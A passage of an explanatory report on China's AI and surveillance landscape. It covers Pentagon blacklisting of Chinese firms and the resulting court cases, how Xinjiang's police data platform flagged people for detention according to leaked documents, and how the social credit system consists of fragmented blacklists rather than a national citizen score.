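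Listing a company bars it from Pentagon contracts and harms its reputation, but does not freeze its assets or stop it from doing business in the United States. From 2027 the Pentagon will also have to avoid buying listed companies' goods and services through other suppliers, according to *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026). Congress also forbade the Pentagon to do business with any company that lobbies for a listed one.

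On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added dozens of companies to the list, in fields from electric vehicles to biotechnology (Cleary, *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms*, 2026). The total rose from about 130 to 188, according to Didi Tang's Associated Press report, *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD* (2026). The Chinese embassy accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and said that Chinese companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate. Two weeks later Beijing announced sanctions on ten American companies with military business.

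Some members of Congress would accept quite distant connections as grounds for listing. In a December 2025 letter proposing additions, the House Select Committee on China (2025) noted that the chief executive of WuXi Biologics, a drug manufacturer, gave a joint lecture with a PLA major general in 2019, and that GenScript, another biotechnology company, employed people with doctorates from a university close to the defence industry. Neither fact is evidence of a sale to the army, and the second would apply to a great many Chinese employers.

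### What the courts have required

Xiaomi, the phone maker, was the first company to win a challenge to a Pentagon listing. The Pentagon had listed it in January 2021 under an older law, when a listing barred Americans from buying a company's shares. As evidence, the Pentagon cited Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and an award that its founder, Lei Jun, had received from MIIT. More than 500 entrepreneurs had won the same award. In March a federal judge in Washington, Rudolph Contreras, blocked the listing because the Pentagon lacked substantial evidence, and in May the Pentagon agreed to drop it.

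Companies have found it harder to win under section 1260H. In July 2025 another judge in Washington, Paul Friedman, upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. In September he also upheld the listing of DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones. According to the law firm White & Case, DJI had complained that the Pentagon relied on outdated wording in the law, ignored evidence the company had submitted and gave it no real chance to respond. White & Case advises other companies that they need a strong factual record, because courts defer heavily to the government on national security.

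DJI also argued that it prohibits military use of its drones. Friedman pointed to modified DJI drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine and replied, "Whether or not DJI’s policies prohibit military use is irrelevant", according to Ha (2025), in *DJI loses lawsuit over classification as Chinese military company*. If a product's usefulness in war counts against its maker even when the maker objects, a company that publishes open-weight models has little control over whether it qualifies as a military company. A court might still distinguish language models from drones, because a developer cannot recall a published file, whereas a drone maker can refuse to sell to a suspicious customer.

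Appeal judges have been more sceptical. In March 2026 they pressed a government lawyer on how broadly the Pentagon reads "contributor" and on the basis for linking Hesai to the Chinese military, according to Foretek's *Judges Scrutinize DOD's Claim Of Hesai's China Military Ties* (2026). On 14 August, the D.C. Circuit held in *SZ DJI Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that Friedman should not have relied only on the unclassified record when he found that DJI contributes to the defence industrial base, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*. The problem, according to Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*, was that the Pentagon had not publicly stated a rationale. DJI stays on the list while Friedman examines the classified evidence.

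That evidence may be strong, but an outsider who hasn't seen it can't tell whether DJI sold drones to the PLA or merely made a product that soldiers like. Any listing that rests partly on secret material has the same problem, so being on the list is weak public evidence of any particular tie.

### Alibaba's place on the list

The Pentagon said it listed Alibaba because the company contributes to the defence industrial base through its affiliation with MIIT. It gave the same reason for Baidu and BYD. This reason has little to do with Qwen or the PLA's purchases, and a large Chinese technology company can hardly avoid dealing with MIIT, which regulates telecommunications and sets industrial policy. The government's best reply is that MIIT is more than a civilian regulator. It also supervises the agency that manages China's defence industry and the seven defence universities that sell so much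 to the PLA. Section 1260H also counts research partnerships and projects with the ministry as affiliation, so the Pentagon has an easier task than it had with Xiaomi. The stated reason still leaves open whether Alibaba's dealings with MIIT contribute to China's defences.

Alibaba sued the Defense Department in San Jose in June. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Didi Tang, 2026) quotes its petition as saying that the designation has "no basis in fact or law". The company also said it was losing backers in the United States. By then it had dropped dozens of lobbyists, whose other clients risked losing Pentagon business because of the link to Alibaba. *Alibaba wins reprieve from US lobbying ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the judge let the company use its lobbyists again while considering whether the lobbying ban was constitutional.

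On 26 October the judge ordered the government to stop enforcing that ban against companies that lobby for Alibaba. Alibaba itself remained on the blacklist. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026) reports the order accurately, but a reader who saw only the headline might think that Alibaba had been removed from the list.

### Can Beijing compel a company to help?

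People who regard every Chinese company as an arm of the state usually begin with Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law. A letter to the chairman of America's stock market regulator, published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott (2025), argues more broadly that military-civil fusion means commercial companies are "systematically mobilized" for defence and intelligence, and that the Party uses internal committees and special shareholdings to exert control that does not appear in a company's filings.

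Lawyers have argued over the text of the intelligence law since Huawei, the telecommunications company, tried to persuade Western governments that it was safe. In 2018 a Beijing law firm, Zhong Lun, told the American telecommunications regulator on Huawei's behalf that Chinese law did not oblige the company to plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that this hardly mattered, because the Party does not need a statute to put pressure on a company and no Chinese court would protect a company that refused. Clarke's argument is more convincing than the one based on Article 7, because it does not depend on how one reads a vague sentence.

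Alibaba's history supports him. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of its financial affiliate, Ant Group, shortly after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. Five months later they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. A company that has been through this would probably comply with a serious request from the army. But these events show only what Beijing can do to Alibaba, not whether the army has asked it for anything.

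Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai made the best-known opposing case in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a CNAS paper of January 2021. They argued that American officials were describing an aspiration as an accomplished fact. Beijing wanted civilian companies to serve the military, but bureaucracy and the established defence conglomerates hindered this, and many private companies preferred other work. The PLA newspaper's complaints about slow participation and the "green channels" in the 2026 plan both fit this account well. Kania and Laskai still thought the policy could do harm, as Kania's later testimony to Congress's China commission makes clear.

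Their paper predates the PLA's interest in open-weight models, which have made a company's reluctance to work with the military less of an obstacle. In 2021 an army office would have needed a private laboratory's cooperation to get its best software, but today it can download DeepSeek and hire 100 Trust. Companies can still withhold unreleased models and expert help, so the visits to Zhipu deserve more attention than another dozen notices mentioning GLM.

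Both sides also tend to overlook ordinary incentives. Sun argues in his article on 100 Trust that American chip restrictions have made Chinese companies more dependent on computing power that the state controls or favours. A company that wants access to it has a reason to look politically reliable, and military contracts are a visible way to do that. If he is right, some companies will seek military work without being ordered to. His evidence comes mostly from one company's marketing and contracts, so it is hard to know how common this is.

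### The American comparison

American AI companies have closer documented ties to their own military than DeepSeek has to the PLA. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies are selling directly to the military, and some of the work involves adapting models to its needs. Few people conclude from this that Google is an arm of the American state. A defence contract is therefore poor evidence that a Chinese company has lost its independence. It is still good evidence that the company supplies the army, which may be all an American investor or university needs to know.

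The US government can compel companies too. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make them put defence orders ahead of other orders. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow its models to be used for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to invoke the act, then labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures.

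So the American and Chinese governments differ more in what a company can do to resist compulsion than in whether they would like to compel it. Anthropic argued with the Pentagon in public and took it to court. No Chinese AI developer is known to have done anything similar to the PLA, and China's Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing cases about acts of state in national defence. Alibaba could not bring the kind of case against the PLA in Hangzhou that it can bring against the American defence department in San Jose. This is a good reason to take the possibility of compulsion seriously, even if nobody can point to an instance of it.

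How much this should worry a foreign customer depends on the product. A business that stores its records on Alibaba's cloud has to consider that Beijing could demand them. Airbnb runs Qwen on American computers and does not send its customers' messages to Alibaba, so Beijing could not get them by ordering Alibaba to hand them over. Airbnb still has to worry about anything Alibaba might have trained into the model before releasing it. The chairmen of the two House committees want to keep Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and the riskier parts of critical infrastructure, wherever the models run. That is defensible as a precaution against hidden flaws, but the PLA's use of the same models adds very little to the case for it.

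## The police data platform in Xinjiang

CETC, a state-owned electronics conglomerate and one of the PLA's main AI suppliers, also built one of the best-documented police systems in China, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform merges records about people in Xinjiang and sends police and local officials the names of those it marks as suspicious. It came into use as the state began to intern Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, about 13 million of whom live in the region. ChinaFile's *Public Security Minister’s Speech Describes Xi Jinping’s Direction of Mass Detentions* (2022) cites an internal speech from June 2018 as support for estimates that the state had interned one to two million people.

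### What the police app contained

Officials used a phone app to report to the platform and receive its instructions. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse-engineer it, working out from its code what data it handled and how it worked. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published by Human Rights Watch in 2019, reports the results. The researchers could not log in without a password, and they did not connect to the police servers. They rebuilt many of the app's screens from its code and read the code for the rest. Someone who knew the app recognised the screenshots. The central system, which chooses whom to flag, remained "largely a black box".

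Code is good evidence of what the designers wanted officers to do, but not of which functions were in use. Human Rights Watch at first mistakenly reported that the app checked faces with software from Face++, a Chinese company, because it had found the company's code in the app. After the company objected, Human Rights Watch confirmed that the code did not work.

The app prompted officers to record a person's height to the centimetre, blood type, car colour, religious and political status, bank account and relatives, all linked to a national identity number. One menu listed 36 types of problematic person, and another listed 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp and many VPNs. The platform also received data from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters and petrol stations, where drivers had to swipe their identity cards.

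Many of the flags were for ordinary behaviour. The platform could flag people for using an unusual amount of electricity, staying abroad too long, driving a car registered to someone else or having a phone go offline. It could also flag them because a relative had bought a new phone number.

Each flag became a task for an officer. If the flag concerned electricity use, the officer received the meter reading and dates, visited the person and chose an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation or "no explanation". The officer then decided whether the police should investigate further. If a checkpoint recognised someone on a watch list, the app could display an instruction to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately. The app also scored officials on how well they did their tasks.

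### From a phone call to a camp

In March 2017 a woman whom Human Rights Watch (2020) calls Ms. T received four calls from a foreign number. The platform, which held the length of the calls to the second, flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". Police questioned her about her sister, who lives abroad, and officials sent her to a camp. When Human Rights Watch called the foreign number, the sister answered. She had heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was now working in a factory and could go home only at weekends, and she believed the work was forced. Human Rights Watch found no sign that prosecutors or courts were involved in such detentions, although China's constitution requires one or the other to approve an arrest.

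Ms. T's case comes from the Aksu List, a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from one part of Aksu prefecture. It gives the reason for each detention, usually in a sentence or two, so officials may have considered factors they did not record. An anonymous source in Xinjiang sent the list to the broadcaster Radio Free Asia in late 2018, and Human Rights Watch received it in 2020.

Human Rights Watch checked the list with Uyghurs abroad, who identified 18 of the detainees as close relatives. It also traced 14 of 27 Chinese phone numbers on the list to WeChat accounts, most of which seemed to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. The source had also sent recordings with embedded coordinates that matched a known camp. Human Rights Watch did not find the names of 20 detainees with criminal records in an official database of court verdicts, but that database is far from complete. The Xinjiang Victims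 Database (Shahit.biz) later matched three people on the list to a separate leaked list of prisoners. The call to Ms. T's sister is probably the best evidence that the list is genuine, because a forger would have needed both her number and her family's story.

Most of the stated reasons for detention have nothing to do with violence. One man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and later let his wife wear a veil. One woman had visited Kashgar once and spent a night in Hotan, both in 2013. Officials attributed about 10 per cent of the detentions to "terrorism" or "extremism", but did not accuse any of these detainees of committing or plotting violence. About four in five of these people were on the list because of what a relative had done.

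### One week of flags

The Aksu List includes only people whom officials detained, so it can't show how many flagged people they let go. The China Cables, classified documents published in 2019 by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), provide some evidence on this. They include a manual for running the camps and four June 2017 bulletins about the platform.

The documents reached the journalists through a chain of exiled Uyghurs, according to ICIJ. James Mulvenon, who authenticates classified Chinese documents at an American intelligence contractor, said they matched the official templates completely. Former detainees also corroborated the contents, which is stronger evidence because a careful forger could copy a template. The app and the Aksu List, which Human Rights Watch obtained separately, describe the same process of flagging, checking and detention.

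The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers 19 to 25 June in four southern prefectures. The platform flagged 24,412 people that week, and officials reported the outcomes.

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" (the camps) | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
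| Under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that officials considered almost everyone the system had flagged worthy of detention. The figures largely support this. Excluding the people officials could not detain and those with no outcome, 89 per cent went to a camp or a cell. In Kashgar prefecture, the numbers for camps, surveillance and "unable to be detained" add up to the 16,354 people flagged, so officials there seem to have cleared nobody. Some figures for the other prefectures do not add up, perhaps because of errors in the document or its translation.

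Another bulletin, *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), shows how the platform produced a list from 1,869,310 Uyghur users of Zapya, an app for sharing files between phones. The platform compared these users with other police lists, such as lists of unauthorised imams, criminal detainees and people linked to someone who had stayed abroad. That left 40,557 people for officials to investigate one by one within three days. If officials could not rule out suspicion, they were to put the person into "concentrated training". Only 32 people in the matched categories had supposedly joined a terrorist organisation.

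Using Zapya was not enough to put someone on this bulletin's final list. The person also had to meet another condition, though it could be as slight as a link to someone who had gone abroad. The bulletin therefore does not support ICIJ's figure of hundreds of thousands of people flagged for investigation merely for using popular apps.

### How much of it was AI

Comparing the Zapya users with police lists requires no AI. If both sets of records contain identity numbers, ordinary database software can find the people who appear in both. A machine-learning system would instead find patterns in records of past cases that distinguish one group from another, and use them to estimate how likely a new person is to belong to either group.

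Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform appeared to follow fixed "if a, then b" rules. One rule was to investigate any driver who was not the car's registered owner. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) contains a similar rule, which picked out 4,122 people who had used one identity card to open and close accounts at least three times. Bulletin No. 14 tells officials to punish people according to the "harmful weights" of their tags, with harsher treatment for people who have several tags.

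*Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation (Kang, 2025), reports that administrators also used a points system. People often had a score out of 100 and lost points for having a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or being Uyghur. The scoring was simple enough to do on paper. If each deduction were ten points, a bearded Uyghur man of 30 would have 70 points left.

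Some of the surrounding equipment did use AI, such as cameras that recognised faces. The central system may also have used machine learning, since Human Rights Watch never saw inside it. CETC and the Xinjiang police opened a laboratory in 2017 to develop more advanced methods of prediction, but its research plans are not evidence that the platform used those methods.

Even the checkpoints were easier to fool than their equipment suggests. Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, knew that outside her own police precinct she should say she had forgotten her identity card and act like a wealthy member of China's Han majority. One day in 2019 she forgot to do this, scanned her card at a shopping mall and set off an alarm, according to ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020).

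The platform depended on extensive human work, so a government elsewhere could buy the same software and still have very little of the data. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor people at home. Police recruited nearly 100,000 officers, according to Kang, and built more than 7,000 outposts, often only a few hundred metres apart. Under a wider campaign, the authorities collected DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65.

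The leaked documents show people deciding what to do about the platform's flags, though a computer may well have produced the flags by itself. Bulletin No. 14, for example, has separate instructions for public officials and students, whom police found "difficult to handle". An official with no proven problem could write a guarantee, and a student could receive only criticism. Descriptions of the platform as AI often leave out the people who made these decisions. The advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs (2026) calls it "AI-powered" and says that authorities flag people "often without any human decision-maker involved".

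Mulvenon went further and told ICIJ that the platform substituted AI for human judgement. An account from Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government, partly supports this. Abliz told Kang that officers heard that "computers cannot lie" and often followed the system's orders without question. But an official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that his area had arrest quotas, so officials detained drunkards, street fighters and people they considered lazy, and accused them of extremism. He said they later grew tired of the checks and helped people pass by asking leading questions, such as whether they had just been working in the fields.

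### Why crude software could do so much harm

The platform could fill the camps without being accurate. According to Abliz, officials would rather detain thousands of innocent people than miss one criminal. Landasoft, a company that supplied software for the platform, once had to fix a bug urgently so that hundreds of people wrongly classified as high-risk could be released. In a system with lawyers and independent courts, they would at least have had a way to contest their detention.

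Rules about relatives spread the harm, because every new suspect brings their relatives under suspicion too. Using a leaked police database from the regional capital, Urumqi, Shahit.biz estimates that the authorities detained 15 to 25 per cent of people tagged as relatives of someone involved in a case of "endangering security" in 2017 or later. Some of them may have had other tags as well, so the relationship may not have been the only cause of their detention.

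Even a much more accurate algorithm would have flagged mostly innocent people. Suppose 1,000 of the 13 million Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang were planning violence, and a test caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 131,000 people, of whom 990 would be planning violence. More than 99 per cent of those flagged would be innocent, and an official who treated the list as proof would detain everyone on it.

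Calling the platform "AI-powered" can therefore mislead readers about what made it dangerous and what would reduce the danger. Denying China advanced chips would not stop police from matching two lists. The decisions to collect everyone's data, set arrest quotas and detain people without trial did far more than AI to make the platform dangerous.

### Beijing's account

The Chinese government says the system is for fighting terrorism. Xinjiang has had serious violence, including riots in 2009 that killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese. Uyghurs also carried out deadly attacks in several Chinese cities from 2013. In 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. China's embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news", described the camps as vocational training centres whose trainees could go home regularly, and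 said there had been no terrorist incident for three years.

The leaked manual contradicts the claim about going home. Its rules required staff to double-lock dormitory doors, prevent escapes and keep people for at least a year. Even if there were no attacks, that is poor evidence that the platform was precise, because a government that locks up a large part of a population will probably detain some would-be attackers along with everyone else.

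In 2025 the Xinjiang government told Kang that its surveillance did not target any ethnic group and that Western countries used the same technology. The first claim has some support, since Human Rights Watch found that most of the behaviour the app flagged had no direct connection to ethnicity or religion. But the points system deducted points for being Uyghur, and the Zapya bulletin's count covered only Uyghur users. Western police do use similar data tools, some of which have caused serious injustice, but this does not answer the objection to interning people without trial.

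### Chinese and American suppliers

CETC won the contract for the platform, and one of its subsidiaries made the app. Kang's investigation found that software from another company, Landasoft in Shanghai, combined the police data into files on individuals. IBM had licensed Landasoft to sell Chinese police i2, a program for analysing connections between people. Landasoft then made its own version. One of its project managers wrote in an email, "The platform is developed based on i2." It is not clear how CETC and Landasoft divided the work.

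The evidence about Landasoft comes from more than 20,000 leaked emails and a large database. Kang (2025), in *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*, says reporters searched for phone numbers in the material and compared it with public records, which confirmed that Landasoft had been an IBM reseller. The three outside experts the Associated Press mentions vouched for a different set of documents, classified blueprints from a defence contractor.

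IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, has prohibited sales to the Xinjiang police since 2015, and has no record that anyone sold i2 to them. According to Kang, leaked emails and marketing posts show that resellers did sell it to police in Xinjiang. Landasoft signed its contracts with the Xinjiang police in autumn 2015, after the break with IBM. If both accounts are right, IBM did not sell the police the platform, but Landasoft learned how to build part of it from IBM's product.

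Xinjiang's police and data systems also ran on more general American products, namely server and database software from Oracle and Microsoft and cloud software from VMware. Engineers told Kang that foreign software was irreplaceable because it performed well and worked with the existing systems. In 2018, Landasoft also opened accounts with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon said Landasoft had used its service very little, and not for the software used in the crackdown. Microsoft said it had deleted any Landasoft data.

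Kang concludes that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. For the Xinjiang platform, the evidence better supports the narrower claim that Chinese companies designed it, modelling it on an American product and building it on American software. American suppliers still bear some responsibility, particularly those that kept selling after reports of mass detention. Dell and VMware sold cloud software and storage to police, or to organisations that supplied them with data, in Tibet and Xinjiang as late as 2022.

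### The platform in 2025 and 2026

*Hardwired Repression* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington research group that studies security threats, describes the platform as still in use. That is plausible, but most of the detailed evidence about its rules comes from 2017 and 2018. The police may have replaced some of those rules with newer methods, or kept them because they were good enough.

More recent records show that the state is still buying surveillance equipment in the region. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), another C4ADS study, used procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that 112,077 of them came from Xinjiang's regional government and run from September 2020 to April 2025. Police bureaus were the main buyers, and they sought AI that identifies people by their physical features.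 One phrase in the full four-region collection is "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". Like the PLA's requests, this phrase shows what a buyer wanted but doesn't establish that the alarm works.

Kondi found that most projects now rely on Chinese distributors, especially the three large telecommunications companies. Hikvision and Uniview, both under American sanctions, are still major manufacturers of the equipment. She argues that restrictions on named foreign manufacturers matter less as China's own industry grows, and wants measures against distributors and users as well. But C4ADS still found references to American and Taiwanese products in Xinjiang government documents about data centres from 2024 and 2025.

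According to a Financial Times article summarised in *The Uyghur Reader*, a digest from the Uyghur Human Rights Project, many of the camps have closed, but mass imprisonment and pervasive surveillance continue. The closures do not show that the police have stopped using the platform, which already had other uses by 2019, including vetting applicants for police jobs and selecting people for work programmes that were often coercive.

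### Is the rest of China like Xinjiang?

Police across China aim to build systems with the same basic design. Human Rights Watch traces the design to national projects from the early 2000s meant to connect separate police databases. In January 2020, CETC had a contract worth about $43 million to build a platform of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, where many Hui Muslims live. Human Rights Watch could not establish how the police there were using it.

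Police data systems in different provinces were not necessarily connected. When the Xinjiang platform lost track of someone's phone or identity card, one of the explanations an officer could choose was that the person had left Xinjiang. A platform with access to police data from other provinces should already have had a record of that. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), which analysed some 76,000 procurement notices from across the country, found that coordination was "partial at best" and that how well the technology worked was uncertain.

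Kondi finds the same surveillance architecture in all four regions she studied. She chose them because surveillance there was especially harmful, so they cannot represent China as a whole. Liu Yuliang, a former civil servant in Xinjiang, told Kang that every Chinese city was copying the Xinjiang model. He had seen new cameras and checkpoints around his home in eastern China, and state security summoned him four days after he returned. His experience is good evidence that surveillance followed him, but he could not know what every city was doing.

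Police surveillance can also badly harm people outside Xinjiang. Kang describes the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province who tried to petition Beijing about the seizure of their land. Police tracked their travel and messages, surrounded their house with cameras and repeatedly stopped them on the way. Kang cites an estimate that at least 55,000 to 110,000 people have been placed under residential surveillance across China in the past decade. This is far fewer than the one to two million interned in Xinjiang, even though China has 1.4 billion people, but the two figures measure different things and the estimate leaves out milder restrictions. Other police forces have bought similar technology without interning a large share of the local population.

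## The social credit system: reports and reality

China's social credit system consists mostly of blacklists and company records that different agencies compile under different rules. It can keep people off planes, but no AI system gives every Chinese citizen a score. Many people abroad who have never heard of the Xinjiang platform believe that one does. In the usual version of this belief, the government tracks what people buy, say and do, adds or subtracts points, and denies low scorers plane tickets, loans and places at good schools.

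### How three schemes became one score

In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an outline for building a "social credit system" by 2020. The Chinese word for credit, *xinyong*, also means trustworthiness, and the outline covered both senses, dealing with loans and taxes as well as food safety, academic fraud and the honesty of officials. The plan did not include an all-encompassing score, according to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a MERICS study by Drinhausen and Brussee (2021).

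The best-known score came from a private company. In January 2015 Alibaba's financial affiliate launched Sesame Credit, a voluntary scheme that rated users from 350 to 950, partly on their shopping and payments. High scorers could rent things without a deposit. Sesame Credit looked like a government trial because the central bank had told the affiliate and seven other companies to prepare for a credit-reporting business, but the bank never licensed it for credit reporting. In October 2015 the American Civil Liberties Union warned of a Chinese citizen score, from 350 to 950, that would be compulsory by 2020. The warning combined Sesame Credit's range with a date set by the State Council.

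For years, people confused the government's social credit system with Sesame Credit, a private company's scoring scheme. In *China's social credit score*, Brussee quotes a claim from European parliamentary debates and online commentary: "If your score drops to 950, you will be subject to re-education." A score of 950 is the highest possible on Sesame Credit's scale.

Some local governments did score their residents. In Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong, adults started with 1,000 points. They lost five for a traffic ticket and gained 30 for a city award for something like a heroic act, *Foreign Policy* reported in 2018. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* examines the 2019 rules of another, unnamed city of one million people. The city had 124 rules for rewarding people and 265 for punishing them. Two-thirds of the offences already violated a law or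 regulation, which leaves about 90 that did not. The city monitored and rewarded its own employees more intensely than ordinary residents.

These schemes are the best evidence for the popular story, but Stanford SCCEI counts only 19 cities out of about 330 that had them. In 2019 an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that helps run social credit, said cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. By the time of the MERICS study, the points schemes had ended or become more limited.

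### The court blacklist

The harshest penalties come from the courts, which have trouble getting people to obey their judgments. In the first half of 2026, winners had to ask the courts to enforce 53 per cent of civil judgments, according to the Supreme People's Court's newspaper. The courts took on 5.8 million new enforcement cases in those six months, and about 41 per cent ended with the debtor paying in full.

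In 2013 the Supreme People's Court put a blacklist of defaulters online, with their names and parts of their identity numbers. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) reports that people on the list cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets or luxury goods. The court's spending rules also stop them from paying for expensive private schools, so a debtor's children can lose their places.

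By July 2019, Chinese courts had blacklisted more than 14.5 million defaulters and blocked about 27.3 million purchases of plane tickets and nearly 6 million of train tickets, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019). The 14.5 million includes people who had since left the list. The ticket figures count blocked purchases, not people, and average more than two for each person ever listed. In March 2019, *The Guardian* had added earlier totals of blocked plane and train ticket purchases and reported the sum as 23 million people banned from buying tickets.

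The *Financial Times* reported that the list held about 8.5 million people in December 2023, roughly 0.6 per cent of the population. In 2024 it shrank for the first time in a decade, according to China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025). It shrank by a further 5.2 per cent in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court's draft work report of March 2026. Huanqiu's *最高法:保持对失信行为高压态势 去年追究拒不执行判决、裁定罪4461人* reports that the courts made 2.34 million new entries that year and restored the credit of 2.67 million.

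The shorter blacklist does not prove that more people can travel. The work report attributes part of the fall to a policy of not listing debtors who have nothing to pay with. But courts can still bar these debtors from planes and high-speed trains under a separate order, and the published blacklist totals exclude these orders.

None of this requires AI, since a judge makes the entry and a ticket office's computer looks up an identity number. People can also evade the restrictions. Cao describes a debtor named Gu, from Jiangsu province, who illegally bought plane and high-speed train tickets and went abroad 25 times. With his own account frozen, he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to his WeChat and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. A court eventually convicted him, one of 4,461 people whom courts held criminally responsible in 2025 for defying rulings. If the government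 knew everyone's purchases and movements, it would presumably have stopped him much sooner.

### Company records and the rules of 2026

Most of the rest concerns businesses. Companies on the market regulator's blacklist of serious offenders find it harder to win tenders and government contracts or borrow from a bank. Under revised rules in force since 15 July 2026, the regulator can list a company for carrying cooking oil by road without a permit or for refusing to recall defective equipment such as lifts and boilers, China Central Television reported. The financial regulator's first blacklist rules took effect on 1 October and cover offences such as obtaining loans by fraud, according to the Economic Information Daily.

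The tax authorities keep a list of people and companies that have committed major tax violations. Liu (2026) reports in *今年已有1219户重大税收违法失信主体修复信用* that the authorities took 12,028 off the list in the first nine months of 2026, 1,219 of them early because they had paid what they owed. Those 1,219 paid 1.355 billion yuan in tax, late fees and fines, an average of about 1.1 million yuan each, so the list is not meant for small lapses.

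China is building something closer to a general rating for companies. The State Council's General Office released a plan for it on 29 March. *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (Backer, 2026) reproduces the plan with a translation. Readers could easily mistake this rating for the citizen score if a headline mentioned a national credit rating but left out the word "enterprise".

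The central government has been trying to standardise penalties for individuals. In March the planning agency and the central bank issued a new national list of permitted punishments. According to an editorial in the business newspaper Yicai, the purpose was to stop local governments and departments from expanding the penalties, and to keep a single lapse from affecting someone for life. Rules on how to clear a bad record took effect in April.

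In November the same two bodies published a list of more than 200 rewards, Xinhua reported. Some come from government, such as faster paperwork, fewer inspections or a better grade in an official credit evaluation. Others come from airlines, banks and internet companies, such as easier air travel and platform memberships. This looks more like the popular image than the tax blacklist does, since private companies will reward people whom the state calls trustworthy. But a government department or other authorised body has to certify each recipient under one of 25 categories, which are in effect honours lists, so most people will presumably not qualify.

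China still has no national law on social credit. Government agencies published a draft in November 2022, but in January 2026 NPC Observer's page on the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*, still marked it as not enacted. The bill is not on any of the lists in the national legislature's 2026 legislative plan, including the list of bills that need more research.

### Reading the regulations

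Jeremy Daum, a scholar at Yale Law School, did much of the early work to correct misreporting of the social credit system. He founded China Law Translate, a site that publishes English versions of Chinese laws and regulations, so other people could check his reading. In interviews, including one with China Law & Policy (2018), he explained that the blacklists did not give anyone a score.

Daum used the documents to find out what information goes into a record, who can impose a penalty and under what law. In *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, he examined two draft directories from 2021, one listing the data that agencies could collect and the other the punishments they could impose. Every item in them needed a basis in law. Daum concluded that social credit was mostly a "bureaucratic interface" for existing legal and regulatory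 systems. He quoted a 2017 article from the foundation's own journal, about rating individuals with big data, as an example of the mistaken view.

Writing for Verfassungsblog, Daum also distinguished three things called social credit: financial credit reporting, blacklists for people and companies that break rules, and moral education about honesty. Only financial credit reporting comes close to covering everyone. Yicai's *China to Go Ahead With One-Off Personal Credit Reset for Small Defaults* reports that the central bank's registry holds data on 1.16 billion people. But the registry records loans, much as credit bureaus do elsewhere.

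In a study for MERICS, Vincent Brussee similarly found the system fragmented and localised, and described it as the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring systems. He wrote in *China's social credit system is actually quite boring* that it is aimed mostly at businesses. Western reporting on the system became a joke in China. Brussee told The Spectator's *Chinese Whispers* about a post on the social network Weibo that mocked it with the line "-278 points: Immediate execution".

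China's regulations are good evidence that there is no national score, because officials could hardly score 1.4 billion people without written rules on how to award points and what they were for. The regulations are weaker evidence of how officials behave, because a rule that every punishment needs a legal basis does not prove that every punishment has one. Stanford SCCEI also found that the model city it studied could adjust its scoring to suit campaigns such as zero-COVID.

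### From Pence's speech to the EU's AI Act

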